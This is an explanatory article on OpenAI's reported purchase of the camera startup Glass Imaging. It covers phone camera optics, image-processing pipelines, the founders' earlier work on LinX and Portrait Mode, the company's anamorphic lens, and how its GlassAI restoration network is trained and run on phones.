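# OpenAI's purchase of the camera startup Glass Imaging

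## The purchase in brief, and how a phone camera makes a picture

On 14 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had bought Glass Imaging, a startup in Los Altos, California, for more than $300 million. Neither company had announced the purchase, according to *OpenAI buys camera startup Glass Imaging for over $300m* (Constantin, 2026). Glass Imaging's camera software, GlassAI, is a neural network (a program that learns its task from examples) that turns the raw readings of a small image sensor into a picture. How much such a network can improve a picture depends on what an ordinary phone camera does to the light before and after it reaches the sensor.

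### The lens

An ideal lens would focus all the light from one point of a scene onto one point on the sensor. In a real lens, light passing through the rim comes into focus at a slightly different distance than light passing through the middle, and the glass bends blue light more strongly than red. The resulting blur and coloured fringes are called aberration. Designers can combine lens elements so that their errors offset each other, but each extra element adds cost and weight, according to *Computational Photography, an AI-powered Slopendium*, a draft textbook on a server at MIT. In a phone, it also adds thickness.

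Photographers describe the opening of a lens by its F-number, which is the focal length divided by the diameter of the opening. The focal length is the distance behind the lens at which light from a faraway object comes to a focus. A lens with a focal length of 13 mm and an opening of 5 mm is an F/2.6 lens. A smaller F-number means a wider opening. At F/1.3, the same lens would have an opening twice as wide and let in four times as much light.

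A wide opening admits rays through the outer zones of the lens, where aberrations are worst. Li, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for Neural ISP in the Small-Pixel Era*, a paper from Glass Imaging itself, attribute a disproportionate share of the blur to these marginal rays. Narrowing the opening blocks them, but diffraction then becomes the main source of blur. Light is a wave, so it spreads when it passes through an opening, and it spreads more when the opening is narrower. Even a flawless lens therefore turns a star into a small disc with faint rings around it.

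Both kinds of blur show up in the point spread function (PSF), the shape into which a camera smears a single point of light. The image on the sensor is the sum of these smears, one for each point in the scene and scaled to that point's brightness, a sum known as a convolution. The PSF varies between lens designs and, within one lens, from the centre of the picture to the corners.

Engineers also measure how much detail reaches the picture by photographing a chart of increasingly fine stripes and comparing the picture's contrast with the chart's. The modulation transfer function, or MTF, is the fraction of contrast that remains at each fineness. It is close to 1 for broad stripes and falls towards 0 for very thin ones. MTF50 is the fineness at which half of the contrast remains. Li and colleagues give it in cycles per millimetre on the sensor, where one cycle is a light stripe and a dark one.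 Unlike counting per pixel, this allows a fair comparison between sensors with different pixel sizes.

### Colour filters, pixels and RAW data

A grid of photodiodes behind the lens, usually one for each pixel, converts light into electric charge. Photodiodes measure brightness but not colour, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of tiny red, green and blue filters, called the colour filter array, and each pixel records only one colour. The usual arrangement is the Bayer pattern, which Bryce Bayer proposed at Kodak in 1975. In every square of four pixels, two have green filters, one has a red filter and one has a blue filter. The sensor outputs one brightness value for each pixel, and these unprocessed values are the RAW data.

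Pixel readings are noisy even when the electronics work perfectly, because photons arrive at random. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average will vary by about 100, or 1%, from one exposure to the next. One that collects only 100 will vary by about 10, or 10%. Small pixels collect fewer photons, so their readings vary more in percentage terms.

Many phone sensors get round this with pixel binning, which adds up the readings of neighbouring pixels under filters of the same colour and treats the group as one large pixel. The filters must therefore be arranged in same-colour blocks of two by two pixels, or four by four in the "hexadeca" pattern that *LatentBurst* (2026) deals with. A 200-megapixel sensor that bins sixteen pixels into one produces a 12.5-megapixel picture, and its 0.56 µm pixels then act like 2.24 µm pixels.

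In bright light the phone can skip the binning and read every pixel separately, but the single-colour blocks make this harder. In a Bayer grid every red pixel touches four green ones, but a pixel in the middle of a four-by-four red block touches none, so the software has to estimate its green value from pixels further away. Traditional methods fail at this, according to *An Extensible and Lightweight Unified Architecture for Demosaicing Pixel-bin Image Sensors* (2026). A phone advertised as having 200 megapixels therefore measures all three colours in far fewer than 200 million places.

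### From RAW data to a picture

The image signal processor (ISP), a dedicated chip or part of one, then runs the RAW data through a chain of operations in a few milliseconds. A modern phone can have more than a dozen ISPs, according to *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025). The order of the operations varies between manufacturers, and so do the algorithms, many of which are trade secrets. The outline below mostly follows Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues' *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), a survey by three Google researchers and one from York University in Toronto.

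The ISP starts by subtracting the small signal that a sensor gives even in total darkness, filling in dead pixels from their neighbours, and brightening the corners, which receive less light than the centre. These steps lose little detail, though brightening the corners also amplifies the noise there.

**Demosaicing** estimates the two colours that each pixel did not record. To find the green value at a red pixel, the software averages the green values around it, giving less weight to neighbours that seem to lie across an edge. Two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are therefore estimates, as Delbracio and colleagues point out. The estimates are very good on smooth surfaces. They go wrong where the scene changes from one pixel to the next, as in woven cloth or small print, causing softened edges, false colours and moiré (broad wavy bands that were not in the scene).

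**Noise reduction** averages each pixel with others that resemble it. A common method, the bilateral filter, gives a neighbour more weight the closer it is and the more similar its brightness. This works well on a clear sky but less well on faint texture. The hairs of a cat in dim light may differ in brightness by no more than the noise does, so a filter strong enough to remove the noise also removes the hairs. A filter that is too weak leaves the grain in, so manufacturers choose the balance they think looks best.

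**Merging a burst** reduces noise with less of that sacrifice. The phone takes several frames in quick succession, typically two to eight, and combines them. Averaging reduces noise by a factor of the square root of the number of frames, so eight frames cut it to about 35% if nothing moves, though something nearly always does. HDR+, the method in Google's Nexus and Pixel phones, merges the RAW frames before demosaicing. It picks one frame close to the press of the shutter as the base, divides it into tiles, and looks for matching tiles in the other frames. If a tile differs from the base by more than noise could explain, HDR+ gives it little weight. The picture may therefore be clean in still areas and grainy around a running child. Cruder merging methods leave ghosts along the edges of moving things.

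A burst can also add some real detail. The hand holding the phone shakes slightly, so the scene shifts on the pixel grid between frames, and a spot that fell under a red filter in one frame falls under a green one in the next. Google's Super Res Zoom uses these shifts in place of ordinary demosaicing. It has to align the frames to within half a pixel, which Delbracio and colleagues describe as difficult or impossible in dark scenes and at magnifications above 2x.

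**Sharpening** usually follows somewhere after noise reduction, partly to make up for the softness that the earlier steps have added.

**Colour and tone** adjustments come near the end of the process in most accounts. The ISP estimates the colour of the light in the scene and divides it out, so that white paper looks white under a yellow lamp. It then adjusts colours to the manufacturer's taste, often using tables that expert viewers have tuned by eye. Tone mapping fits the sensor's range of brightness (1,024 levels on a typical phone, up to 16,384 on a large camera) into the 256 or 1,024 levels of the output file, so distinct brightness levels in a shadow or a cloud can end up as the same value. Finally, the phone compresses the picture, usually as a JPEG, which discards more fine detail.

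*A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (Cho, Ferradans and colleagues, 2026), a study with authors from the camera-testing company DXOMARK, identifies noise reduction and demosaicing as the main sources of distortion in its test pipeline, with a further loss from JPEG compression. The ranking partly reflects the study's design, which uses colour and tone steps that a computer can reverse exactly. A phone that adjusts tone differently in each part of the picture could lose more at the tone step.

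Early steps also create problems for later ones. Demosaicing spreads the random error of one pixel over its neighbours, so an isolated speck reaches the noise filter as a coloured blotch, which is harder to tell from real detail. *FreqAdapt* (2026) lists such cumulative errors and lost information as a known weakness of step-by-step processing. GlassAI instead handles demosaicing, noise reduction, sharpening and the merging of frames in a single pass, according to Riley (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly buys AI camera startup Glass Imaging for more than $300M*.

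### Why sharpening does not bring detail back

The most popular sharpening method, unsharp masking, is older than digital photography. Software does it by making a blurred copy of the picture, subtracting it from the original to leave only the edges, and adding some of that difference back to the original.

For example, a blurred edge in a row of five pixels might run from dark to bright with the values 50, 50, 100, 150, 150. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours gives a blurred copy of about 50, 67, 100, 133, 150. Subtracting the copy from the original and adding the whole difference back to the original gives 50, 33, 100, 167, 150. The dark side of the edge is now darker and the bright side brighter, so the edge looks crisper, although it is just as wide as before. The overshoot on either side can become visible as a halo.

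Now suppose the scene contained thin black and white stripes, and the lens blurred them into an even grey, with every pixel at 100. The blurred copy is identical to the original, so the difference is zero everywhere and sharpening returns the same grey.

Most real cases lie between these two. If 5% of the contrast of fine stripes has survived the blur, an unsharp mask at the strength used above can at most double it to 10%, and it also doubles the noise at that level of detail. The mask's setting is also the same for every lens. Li and colleagues found hardly any gain when they simulated a telephoto camera with 0.55 µm pixels at F/2.6. MTF50 for horizontal detail was 186 cycles per millimetre straight after demosaicing and 191 after the whole conventional chain, including sharpening. Their employer sells the alternative, so they had reason to want the conventional chain to do badly, and the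 one they built was simple, with only a light mask. A heavier mask would have given a higher figure, but with more noise and stronger halos.

Deconvolution instead uses the PSF to calculate what fraction of the contrast the lens preserved at each level of detail, then divides by that fraction. Stripes that kept 5% of their contrast are multiplied by 20, which would restore them completely if there were no noise. The noise is multiplied by 20 too, so practical methods amplify less wherever noise outweighs signal. Deconvolution also requires a known PSF. Estimating the blur from the picture alone has no unique answer, because a soft picture might show a sharp scene through a poor lens or a soft scene through a perfect one. Where the lens has removed the contrast completely, multiplication can't restore it, and any detail a program adds there is based on what pictures usually look like.

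### Six pixels under one spot of light

Phone makers have kept adding pixels. The telephoto cameras of the Honor Magic8 Pro and the Xiaomi 15 Ultra both have 200 megapixels, an F/2.6 lens and a pixel pitch (the distance between the centres of adjacent pixels) of 0.56 µm. Diffraction limits the detail those pixels can record.

The central disc of a diffraction spot has a diameter of about 2.44 × wavelength × F-number. Green light has a wavelength of about 0.55 µm, so at F/2.6 the disc measures

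2.44 × 0.55 µm × 2.6 ≈ 3.5 µm.

A single point therefore becomes a disc a little over six pixels across, covering about thirty pixels, even through a lens with no aberrations. The disc is brightest in the middle, so two points can be less than 3.5 µm apart and still look like two. Through a perfect F/2.6 lens, green stripes keep half of their contrast up to about 280 cycles per millimetre, and beyond roughly 700 they lose all of it. A grid of 0.56 µm pixels could in principle record up to about 890 cycles per millimetre, at two pixels per cycle, so it is already finer than any pattern that can reach it.

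Suppose a manufacturer now halves the pixel pitch to 0.28 µm and keeps the same lens. The sensor has four times as many pixels, and the 3.5 µm disc is about twelve pixels wide. Each pixel catches a quarter of the light, which doubles its relative noise. The extra pixels still help somewhat, because each records only one colour and a denser mosaic leaves smaller gaps for demosaicing to fill. Li and colleagues simulated this kind of change by reducing the pitch from 0.75 to 0.35 µm with the opening fixed at F/2.6. They scored the conventionally processed pictures with LPIPS, a measure of how different a picture looks from a perfect version, where lower is better. The score improved from 0.380 to 0.347 at 0.55 µm, then worsened to 0.374 at 0.35 µm, so the pictures were about as good as at the start despite having more than four times as many pixels. Noise and diffraction both grew worse relative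 to the pixels, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

To benefit from smaller pixels, the manufacturer also has to widen the lens opening. The Oppo Find X9 Pro combines a pixel pitch of 0.5 µm with an F/2.1 telephoto lens, which shrinks the diffraction disc to 2.8 µm, again somewhat under six pixels. Pixels of 0.28 µm would need a lens of about F/1.3. At that width, much more light passes through the edge of the lens, and the resulting aberration brings back much of the blur that the smaller disc removed, unless the lens has more elements or a later step corrects for it.

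### Thin lenses, small sensors, little light

A large camera avoids much of this because of its size. Delbracio and colleagues put a typical phone sensor of 2021 at roughly 5 by 4 mm, against 36 by 24 mm for a full-size professional camera, which has 43 times the area. They estimate that the phone's small opening admits about a hundredth as much light. Phone sensors have grown since then. One with 200 million pixels, each 0.56 µm wide, covers about 63 mm², which is three times the area of the 2021 sensor but a fourteenth of the large one. Thickness is harder to add. A longer focal length needs a longer path for the light, so to provide zoom, some phones now use a prism to turn the light sideways and run the path along the inside of the case.

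Smaller devices have even less room for optics. Riley reports that Glass Imaging has pitched its software for drones and wearables as well as phones, because their optics are too cramped to produce a clean image on their own. If one of those telephoto cameras were shrunk to half its size in every direction, at the same F-number, its aberrations would shrink too, but the diffraction spot would stay the same size because it depends only on wavelength and F-number. A sensor that had room for about 2,600 such spots from side to side would then have room for about 1,300. It would also collect a quarter of the light. Making up for that with a longer exposure would mean holding the camera still for four times as long, which is difficult with a device that someone is wearing.

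## The founders' earlier work and the anamorphic lens, 2011 to 2022

Before Ziv Attar became chief executive of Glass Imaging, he founded a company in Israel on the idea that splitting a camera into several smaller ones can make it thinner.

### LinX and the camera with several lenses

Attar had been a senior optics specialist at the defence company Rafael. He started LinX Imaging with Andrey Tovchigrechko, a former algorithm developer at Samsung, according to domain-b's *Apple acquires Israeli DSLR-quality camera technology company LinX* (2015). LinX's presentation *Array Camera Technology update* (2014) dates the founding to June 2011, but text Attar emailed to a trade blog, published as *LinX Imaging's Multi-Aperture Camera Offers Refocusing, Shallow DoF, HDR, 3D Depth Map* (2012), dates it to 2009.

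A larger sensor needs a longer focal length to take in the same view, which makes the camera thicker. Dividing the sensor area equally between two sensors shortens each sensor's sides, and therefore the focal length, by a factor of √2, about 1.4. With four sensors the factor is 2. In a June 2014 press release, LinX Imaging said its cameras were 1.4 to 2 times shorter than ordinary ones, which matches the factors for arrays of two and four sensors.

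Splitting the camera also lets some sensors go without colour filters, which block most of the light that reaches them. LinX estimated that a monochrome sensor captures three times as much light. The software can then take fine brightness detail from the monochrome picture and colour from the colour picture. One module in the 2014 presentation, meant for very slim phones, had two 5-megapixel sensors and measured about 5 by 11 by 3.2 mm. By LinX's estimate, it cost roughly half as much as a leading phone's camera.

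LinX also showed photographs from a two-sensor camera beside those of an iPhone 5s. Both cameras had 8 megapixels in total, and the LinX pictures were cleaner. LinX's pixels were 2.0 µm wide and the iPhone's were 1.5 µm, so eight million of them covered 32 mm² in the LinX camera and 18 mm² in the iPhone. Some of the advantage therefore came from having more silicon to catch light.

Each lens in an array captures the scene from a slightly different place. Nearby objects shift more between the pictures than distant ones, so the software can't just lay one picture over another. LinX used these shifts to calculate depth maps, which record a distance for each pixel, and proposed using the maps to replace backgrounds, measure objects and add artificial blur.

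Apple bought LinX in April 2015. The price is usually reported as about $20 million, a figure that Weiss (2015), in *Apple Acquires LinX Camera Technology Vendor for $20M*, traced to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story of 14 April. The Israeli business paper Globes was more cautious in *Apple acquires Israeli co LinX Imaging for $20m*, citing sources who said that the two companies had been in talks at about that price. Apple gave only its standard statement that it buys smaller companies from time to time, and LinX declined to comment, so the figure remains unconfirmed.

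MacRumors' *A Look at LinX Camera Technology* (2015) suggested that Apple's purchase of LinX might let it make an iPhone whose camera no longer stuck out of the back, but Apple used paired cameras for something else.

### Tom Bishop's work on blur and light fields

Tom Bishop, Glass Imaging's other founder, wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh in 2008 on restoring blurred photographs when the blur is unknown. That problem has no unique answer, so a program has to make assumptions about what photographs look like. Bishop's assumptions varied between regions of the image, so that grass could keep its texture while the sky stayed smooth.

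He then moved to Heriot-Watt University, also in Edinburgh, where he worked on light-field cameras. These have a sheet of tiny lenses, called microlenses, just in front of the sensor. Each microlens spreads the light it receives over a patch of pixels according to the direction the light came from. The camera records many slightly different views at once, much as an array of cameras does, but loses much of the sensor's resolution. *Light Field Superresolution* (2009), by Bishop, Zanetti and Favaro, describes a prototype with a 16-megapixel sensor behind about 250 by 250 microlenses. Ordinary processing produces one pixel for each microlens, so the finished picture would have had only about 62,000 pixels.

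Bishop and his colleagues recovered some of the lost detail by calculating how the optics had scrambled it. They worked out the camera's PSF for points at each distance, since a point's distance determines which microlenses its light passes through. Next they estimated a depth map by matching the views. They used the map to look up the right PSF for each part of the picture, then searched for the sharp scene that best fit all the views together. They also favoured scenes with realistic texture, as Bishop had in his thesis.

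In a simulated test, where the team supplied the true depth, resolution rose about sevenfold along each axis. Results from real photographs were worse. Small errors in calibrating the prototype left visible artefacts, and the team had to rely more on its assumptions about texture, which smoothed the result. The method was also slow. A tile of 200 by 300 pixels took 30 to 50 rounds of calculation at about 20 seconds each, or 10 to 17 minutes, and a 12-megapixel photograph contains 200 such tiles.

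Bishop and Favaro (2012), in *The Light Field Camera*, found that a light field camera gives reasonably sharp images at nearly all distances except a narrow range where an ordinary camera would be sharpest. Light from each point in that range reaches only one microlens, so there are no extra views from which to rebuild the detail.

Bishop later returned to two parts of this work. At Apple he worked on depth from paired views, and at Glass Imaging he worked on undoing a measured blur, this time with a neural network on a phone's chip.

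### How Portrait Mode works

Large cameras blur the background behind a portrait because their lens openings are wide, but phone lenses keep almost everything in focus. Portrait Mode, which Apple introduced on the iPhone 7 Plus, adds the blur with software. The phone has two 12-megapixel rear cameras, equivalent to 28 mm and 56 mm lenses on a full-size camera, according to Apple's *Capturing Depth in iPhone Photography* (2017).

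The phone takes a picture with each camera at the same moment. The 28 mm camera captures a view twice as wide as the other's, so the software enlarges the middle of the wider picture to match.

**Disparity.** The software then looks for the same features in both pictures and measures how far each has shifted sideways. This shift is the disparity. The lines from an object to the two lenses form a triangle, and the lines from the lenses to the sensors form a smaller one with the same proportions, which gives

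disparity = focal length × baseline ÷ distance,

where the baseline is the distance between the lenses. If the focal length is in pixels, meaning its length divided by the pixel pitch, the disparity comes out in pixels too.

Take a baseline of 10 mm and a focal length of 6,000 pixels, which is roughly right for a 12-megapixel camera with this narrower view. A person 1.5 m away has a disparity of

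6,000 × 10 mm ÷ 1,500 mm = 40 pixels.

A wall 6 m away has a disparity of 10 pixels and a tree 60 m away has a disparity of 1 pixel, so precision falls quickly with distance. Measuring the person's disparity as 39 pixels instead of 40 would place them about 4 cm too far away, but the same one-pixel error would place the wall 67 cm too far away.

The software repeats this across the picture to produce a depth map, which has holes in it. A blank white wall has no features to match, noise hides features in the dark, and a finger over one lens removes the second view. The software fills the holes using neighbouring depths or the colour picture.

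Apple also can't remove one error. The lenses hang on springs and move to counteract shaking hands, so the exact positions of their centres are always unknown. This adds the same unknown amount to every disparity. If it adds 3 pixels, the person's disparity becomes 43 pixels and the wall's becomes 13, and their calculated distances become 1.4 m and 4.6 m instead of 1.5 m and 6 m. But the two disparities still differ by 30 pixels, and the blur depends only on that difference.

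**Artificial blur.** The software keeps the subject sharp and spreads each background point into a disc, making the disc larger the more its disparity differs from the subject's. This closely imitates real optics. The blur formula that Bishop and his colleagues used for the main lens of their light-field camera can be rearranged as

blur diameter ≈ focal length × opening × (1 ÷ subject distance − 1 ÷ background distance).

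The blur equals the difference between two disparities, with the width of the lens opening in place of the baseline. Two small lenses 10 mm apart can therefore measure the blur one lens 10 mm wide would produce, which is 30 pixels for the wall in the example. A phone lens with an opening of 2.5 mm would blur the wall by 7.5 pixels. To imitate a 56 mm lens at F/2, whose opening is 28 mm wide, the software should spread each point of the wall over about 84 pixels.

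Bishop said in Computer Vision News' *Glass Imaging* (2022) that artefacts still appear where someone's hair meets a complicated background. A strand of hair may be only a few pixels wide, so a small error in the depth map puts it on the wrong side of the border between person and background.

Accounts differ in how much credit they give the two founders for Portrait Mode. According to the biographies for CXOTalk's interview *Ex-Apple Engineers* (2025), Attar led various photography projects at Apple, including Portrait Mode, and Bishop developed core technology for Portrait Mode between 2013 and 2018. One of their investors wrote in LDV Capital's *Glass Imaging To Enable Smartphone Cameras To Replace Professional DSLR Cameras* that Attar led its development. Optics and Photonics News' *Glass Imaging Secures US$20 Million* (2025) says the two co-led the team. None of these accounts cites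 Apple.

The timing and subject of LinX's work are consistent with a link to the iPhone 7 Plus. LinX had proposed artificial blur from depth maps in 2014, and Apple had owned the company for more than a year when the phone went on sale. But the camera hardware was not a LinX design. Apple used two colour cameras with different lenses, which also gave the phone a zoom. LinX preferred to pair a colour sensor with a monochrome one, and had written that two colour sensors would give only low-quality depth maps and no practical gain in picture quality.

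### A lens that is wider than it is tall

Attar and Bishop started Glass Imaging in 2019. The company's first patent, Attar's *Forming combined image by imaging system with rotatable reflector* (2021), covers a camera with a rotating mirror that sends different parts of a scene to the sensor one after another. By 2022, when the founders presented their first product to the press, they had settled on a different design, an anamorphic lens, which magnifies more in one direction than the other. Filmmakers have long used such lenses to squeeze a wide scene onto ordinary film, and the picture is stretched back for the screen.

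The lens in a folded camera lies along the inside of the phone, so the thickness of the case doesn't limit its length, according to Optics for Hire's *The future of mobile optics, Apple patent filings*. The thickness still limits its diameter, so a round lens mounted this way in a phone 8 mm thick has to be less than 8 mm across.

If the case leaves room for a lens 6 mm tall, a round opening can be at most 6 mm across, with an area of π/4 × 6 × 6 ≈ 28 mm². The phone has plenty of room across its width, so an oval opening could be 12 mm wide and 6 mm tall. Its area would be π/4 × 12 × 6 ≈ 57 mm², which admits twice as much light. A round opening 12 mm across would admit four times as much light as the 6 mm one, but the lens wouldn't fit.

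The focal length has to change too. If the lens has a focal length of 12 mm from top to bottom and 24 mm from side to side, it works at F/2 in both directions. The image on the sensor is then twice as wide as it should be, so a round plate becomes an oval. The sensor must also be twice as wide, and each square millimetre receives as much light as before, so the total light again doubles. Software then halves the width of the picture, or doubles its height, to make the plate round again.

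The same technique makes room for a larger sensor. According to PetaPixel's *Startup Uses Anamorphic Lenses to Improve Smartphone Image Quality* (2022), Glass Imaging proposed a sensor measuring 24 by 8 mm, compared with 7 by 5 mm in an iPhone. In a folded camera, the long side can run across the phone, so only the 8 mm side has to fit within its thickness. A sensor of the same width with ordinary proportions would measure 24 by 16 mm, making it twice as tall.

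Glass Imaging advertised 11 times the imaging area of an iPhone. That figure is based on the corrected picture, as though it had come from a 24 by 16 mm sensor with an area of 384 mm², compared with the iPhone's 35 mm². If the software shrank the long side instead of stretching the short one, the corrected picture would measure 12 by 8 mm, or 2.7 times the iPhone's area. The physical sensor is the fairer basis for comparison because it collects the light. The proposed sensor covers 192 mm², 5.5 times the iPhone's area, so it would collect 5.5 times as much light at the same F-number. Attar claimed about nine times as much light and Bishop ten, which would require a wider opening relative to the focal length as well as the larger sensor.

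The wide opening would also have blurred backgrounds optically. Bishop argued that this would avoid Portrait Mode's trouble with hair and would work for video too.

PetaPixel also reported several drawbacks of the design. It allowed no optical zoom, though the company said that cropping the picture from so large a sensor would still beat the optical zoom on most phones. Autofocus was also harder, probably because the lens's two focal lengths require different movements. To focus on something nearby, a simple lens has to move away from the sensor by about its focal length squared, divided by the distance to the subject. For a subject 1 m away, that is 0.14 mm for the 12 mm focal length and 0.58 mm for the 24 mm one. Moving the whole lens as one piece can't achieve both, so vertical and horizontal lines would come into focus at different positions.

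An anamorphic camera can also separate finer details from left to right than from top to bottom, because diffraction spreads light less across the wide side of an opening than across the narrow side. In *Noncircular aperture imaging system* (2018), engineers at Sandia National Laboratories patented a camera that works around this by combining several pictures taken with the lens turned to different angles. This method would be awkward in a phone.

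The last drawback was heavy distortion and aberration, which Glass Imaging planned to remove with a neural network. Its sample pictures looked much better than those of an iPhone 13 Pro Max, but the company had made the comparison itself. An investor from LDV Capital, who had already put money into the company, described a prototype about the size of his little finger, wired to an iPad, that could photograph a number plate a block and a half away. He thought the result was better than a large Nikon on a tripod could produce.

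### Designing the lens and the network together

Lens designers usually make the sharpest lens they can within a given size and cost, and software engineers then work with the images it produces. Attar and Bishop wanted to design the lens and the software together. The designer could then leave in flaws that software can correct, in exchange for a thinner or cheaper lens or a larger sensor. In 2022 Attar said that the company had begun building a tool for this, and the company later called the work Deep Optics.

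The best lens for a neural network may produce pictures that look worse before processing. Suppose one lens keeps 70% of the contrast of medium stripes and none of the contrast of fine ones, while a second keeps 40% and 20%. An unprocessed picture from the first may well look crisper. But software can recover both sets of stripes from the second by multiplying their contrast by 2.5 and 5, with some extra noise, whereas it can't recover the fine stripes that the first lens erased.

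The tool finds such designs with a simulated camera, which Neerja Aggarwal, an engineer at Glass Imaging, outlined in *Computational Imaging*, a set of slides dated March 2026. The simulation starts with a perfectly sharp scene. The program traces rays from the scene through a virtual lens to calculate the blur, and adds the sensor's noise. A neural network reconstructs the scene from the degraded image, and the program measures the difference between the reconstruction and the original.

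The program then works backwards from the error, calculating how much it would rise or fall if each adjustable number in the lens, such as the curvature of a surface or the gap between two elements, changed slightly. These rates of change are called gradients. The same calculation produces gradients for the network's settings. The program adjusts all the numbers and settings slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process with another scene. After many rounds, the lens and the network have adapted to each other.

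This takes a lot of ray tracing, because every change to the lens changes the blur. Aggarwal reported that the company's tool, which runs on graphics chips, matched the results of the commercial lens-design program Zemax and was about 100 times faster. The match shows that the physics is right, but not that a factory could make the lens accurately enough. A lens that strays from the design will produce a blur the network wasn't trained on.

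Aggarwal's main example was an F/1 anamorphic telephoto lens for a phone. At F/1, each square millimetre of sensor would receive about seven times as much light as in the F/2.6 telephoto cameras of the Honor Magic8 Pro and the Xiaomi 15 Ultra, and the diffraction disc would shrink from 3.5 µm to 1.3 µm. But aberration would be severe at such a wide aperture, which makes the lens a good test for joint design.

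The slides give the lens's MTF before and after joint optimisation. They also compare pictures restored by a network alone with pictures from a lens and network designed together, and Aggarwal reported more detail in the latter. This is the right comparison for judging whether changing the lens as well as the software helps. However, the example is the company's own, covers only one lens, and was probably simulated, since the original scene appears beside the restored versions. Aggarwal also showed a prototype of an anamorphic lens, so the company had not given up on the hardware.

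### Why no phone has used the lens

No phone with the anamorphic lens is known to have gone on sale, and Glass Imaging has not publicly explained why. In August 2022 Bishop hoped to bring the design to market "in the next couple of years", starting with expensive phones. The company then had about six people plus consultants, and it still had to adapt its prototypes for mass production, secure suppliers and persuade phone makers to license the design. Before investing, LDV Capital had talked with the founders mainly about whether the lens could fit into phone makers' supply chains and yearly production cycles.

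A phone maker that wanted the lens would have needed a new sensor shape, a new autofocus mechanism and space inside the case, all before it could be sure of the result. The restoration software worked with existing hardware, and by 2025 Glass Imaging could train a network for an existing camera in a few days. That year Attar said changes to camera hardware were a long-term prospect, meaning three years or more, but might come sooner. The company probably sold the software first because customers could adopt it more easily. There is no evidence that the lens itself failed.

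Glass Imaging kept working on the lens. TREA's *Ziv Attar*, a list of his patents, includes a Glass Imaging application from May 2024 for mounting anamorphic lenses and one from February 2025 for a movable non-symmetric lens. In June 2025 the company was still offering a combined lens and software system, now with a sensor twice the usual size. But the Honor 600, the phone it promoted in June 2026, has no anamorphic lens. The phone uses the company's software with an ordinary main camera, according to PetaPixel's *Years in the Making, Glass Imaging Is Delivering on its Promise* (2026).

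## GlassAI, 2023 to 2025: one neural network for each camera

Glass Imaging first planned to use its neural network to correct the flaws of its anamorphic lens. Ordinary phone lenses have flaws too, and by November 2023 the company was offering the software without its own lens. In PetaPixel's *New Neural Network Could Majorly Improve Smartphone Photography*, Attar described the product as a software library for phone makers, with a custom network for each camera on a phone.

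At that time the company trained separate networks for bright light, low light and zoom. A phone with wide, ultra-wide, telephoto and selfie cameras would therefore have needed twelve networks. Attar expected the software to reach some phones in 2024, but in the 2025 interview with CXOTalk Bishop still described shipping as in the future.

### Measuring a camera and training its network

Work on a new camera begins in a purpose-built lab with robotic equipment. The company keeps its exact method secret, but Attar told CXOTalk that someone could take similar measurements by hand by photographing a chart of black squares on a white background and looking at the RAW data. The printed edge is sharp, but in the data the change from black to white spans three to five pixels.

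Suppose the pixels across such an edge read 0, 10, 50, 90 and 100. The steps between them, 10, 40, 40 and 10, show the profile of the blur in that direction. A perfect lens would produce a single step of 100. If one side of the edge looks greenish and the other magenta, the lens is putting different colours in slightly different places. Noise is simpler to measure, because repeated pictures of an evenly lit grey card show how much each pixel's reading varies.

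Measuring a camera is difficult because there are so many conditions to cover. The blur changes from the centre of the picture to the corners, and it also depends on the subject's distance, small autofocus errors and the position of the lens as it moves to counteract shaking hands. The noise changes with the amount of light. Attar guessed that one person would need about a year to measure a single camera. He said the lab does it in a few hours to two days and collects terabytes of data.

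Next come the training examples, which are pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair is RAW data with the camera's flaws in it, and the other is a clean version of the same scene. Li and colleagues write that the company typically gets its pairs from real cameras through the lab process, without giving the details. They do explain how they made simulated pairs for their 2026 experiment on pixel size:

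1. Take a sharp picture and blur it with the camera's PSF, which differs between red, green and blue light.
2. At each pixel, keep only the colour that the filter there lets through.
3. Add as much noise as the sensor would produce.

The original picture is the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything. The two versions also line up exactly, which is hard to achieve by photographing a scene once with a phone and once with a large camera. Li and colleagues used more than 11,000 pairs for each simulated camera.

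Training works as in the joint design of lens and network, except that the lens stays fixed. A program scores the network's pictures against the clean ones and adjusts the network's settings. After about 100,000 rounds, the network has learned what this lens and sensor do to a scene and, from thousands of examples, what scenes tend to look like. The two kinds of knowledge are mixed in the same settings.

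Attar said that training takes between a few hours and two days, so the whole process could start on Monday and finish by Thursday, with 20 or 30 minutes of human work. He compared this with the hundreds or thousands of people who, he said, spend months tuning the cameras of a new phone. The comparison somewhat favours GlassAI, because phone makers also have to choose colours and tones, which the company normally leaves to them. Aggarwal's slides of March 2026 give one to two weeks for a network that is ready to ship.

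Mass-produced lenses of the same model also differ slightly in how they blur an image. A network trained on one phone has to correct the blur on all the others. Li and colleagues left this variation between devices to future work.

### Running the network on a phone

For years, phones used neural networks only on small copies of a picture, such as to find a face. A network that restores detail has to process every pixel at full resolution. Attar said in 2023 that phone chips had become capable of this only in the previous year or so. The neural processing unit, or NPU, is the part of the chip that does this work. It is built to do large numbers of multiplications and additions, using little power for each.

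Glass Imaging adapts each trained network to a particular chip. By 2025 it was offering versions for Qualcomm's chips, which run most Android phones, and had demonstrated GlassAI on iPhones. In January 2026 it extended the offer to video on the same family of Qualcomm chips, in a press release titled *GlassAI Enables Real-Time RAW Video Processing on Snapdragon® 8 Elite*.

One of the adaptations simplifies the network without changing its output. During training, some layers have parallel paths whose results are added together, which makes the network easier to train. Afterwards the engineers can merge the paths into one, much as 3*x* + 2*x* + *x* can be stored as 6*x*.

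The software processes each picture in three steps, according to Aggarwal's slides. It first aligns the frames of the burst, and the network turns them into one full-colour picture. A final stage combines exposures if the scene has very bright and very dark parts, and adjusts the tones.

The network's output is normally linear, so twice the light gives twice the value. Phone makers can then apply their own colours. Attar pointed out that if ten of them bought the same finished look, their pictures would all have the same colours, and that taste in colour varies between countries and over time. Bishop said the company could also supply the colour and tone steps.

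### Inside the network, and what a picture costs

Li and colleagues published a description of the network in 2026. The versions in the earlier demonstrations may have been different.

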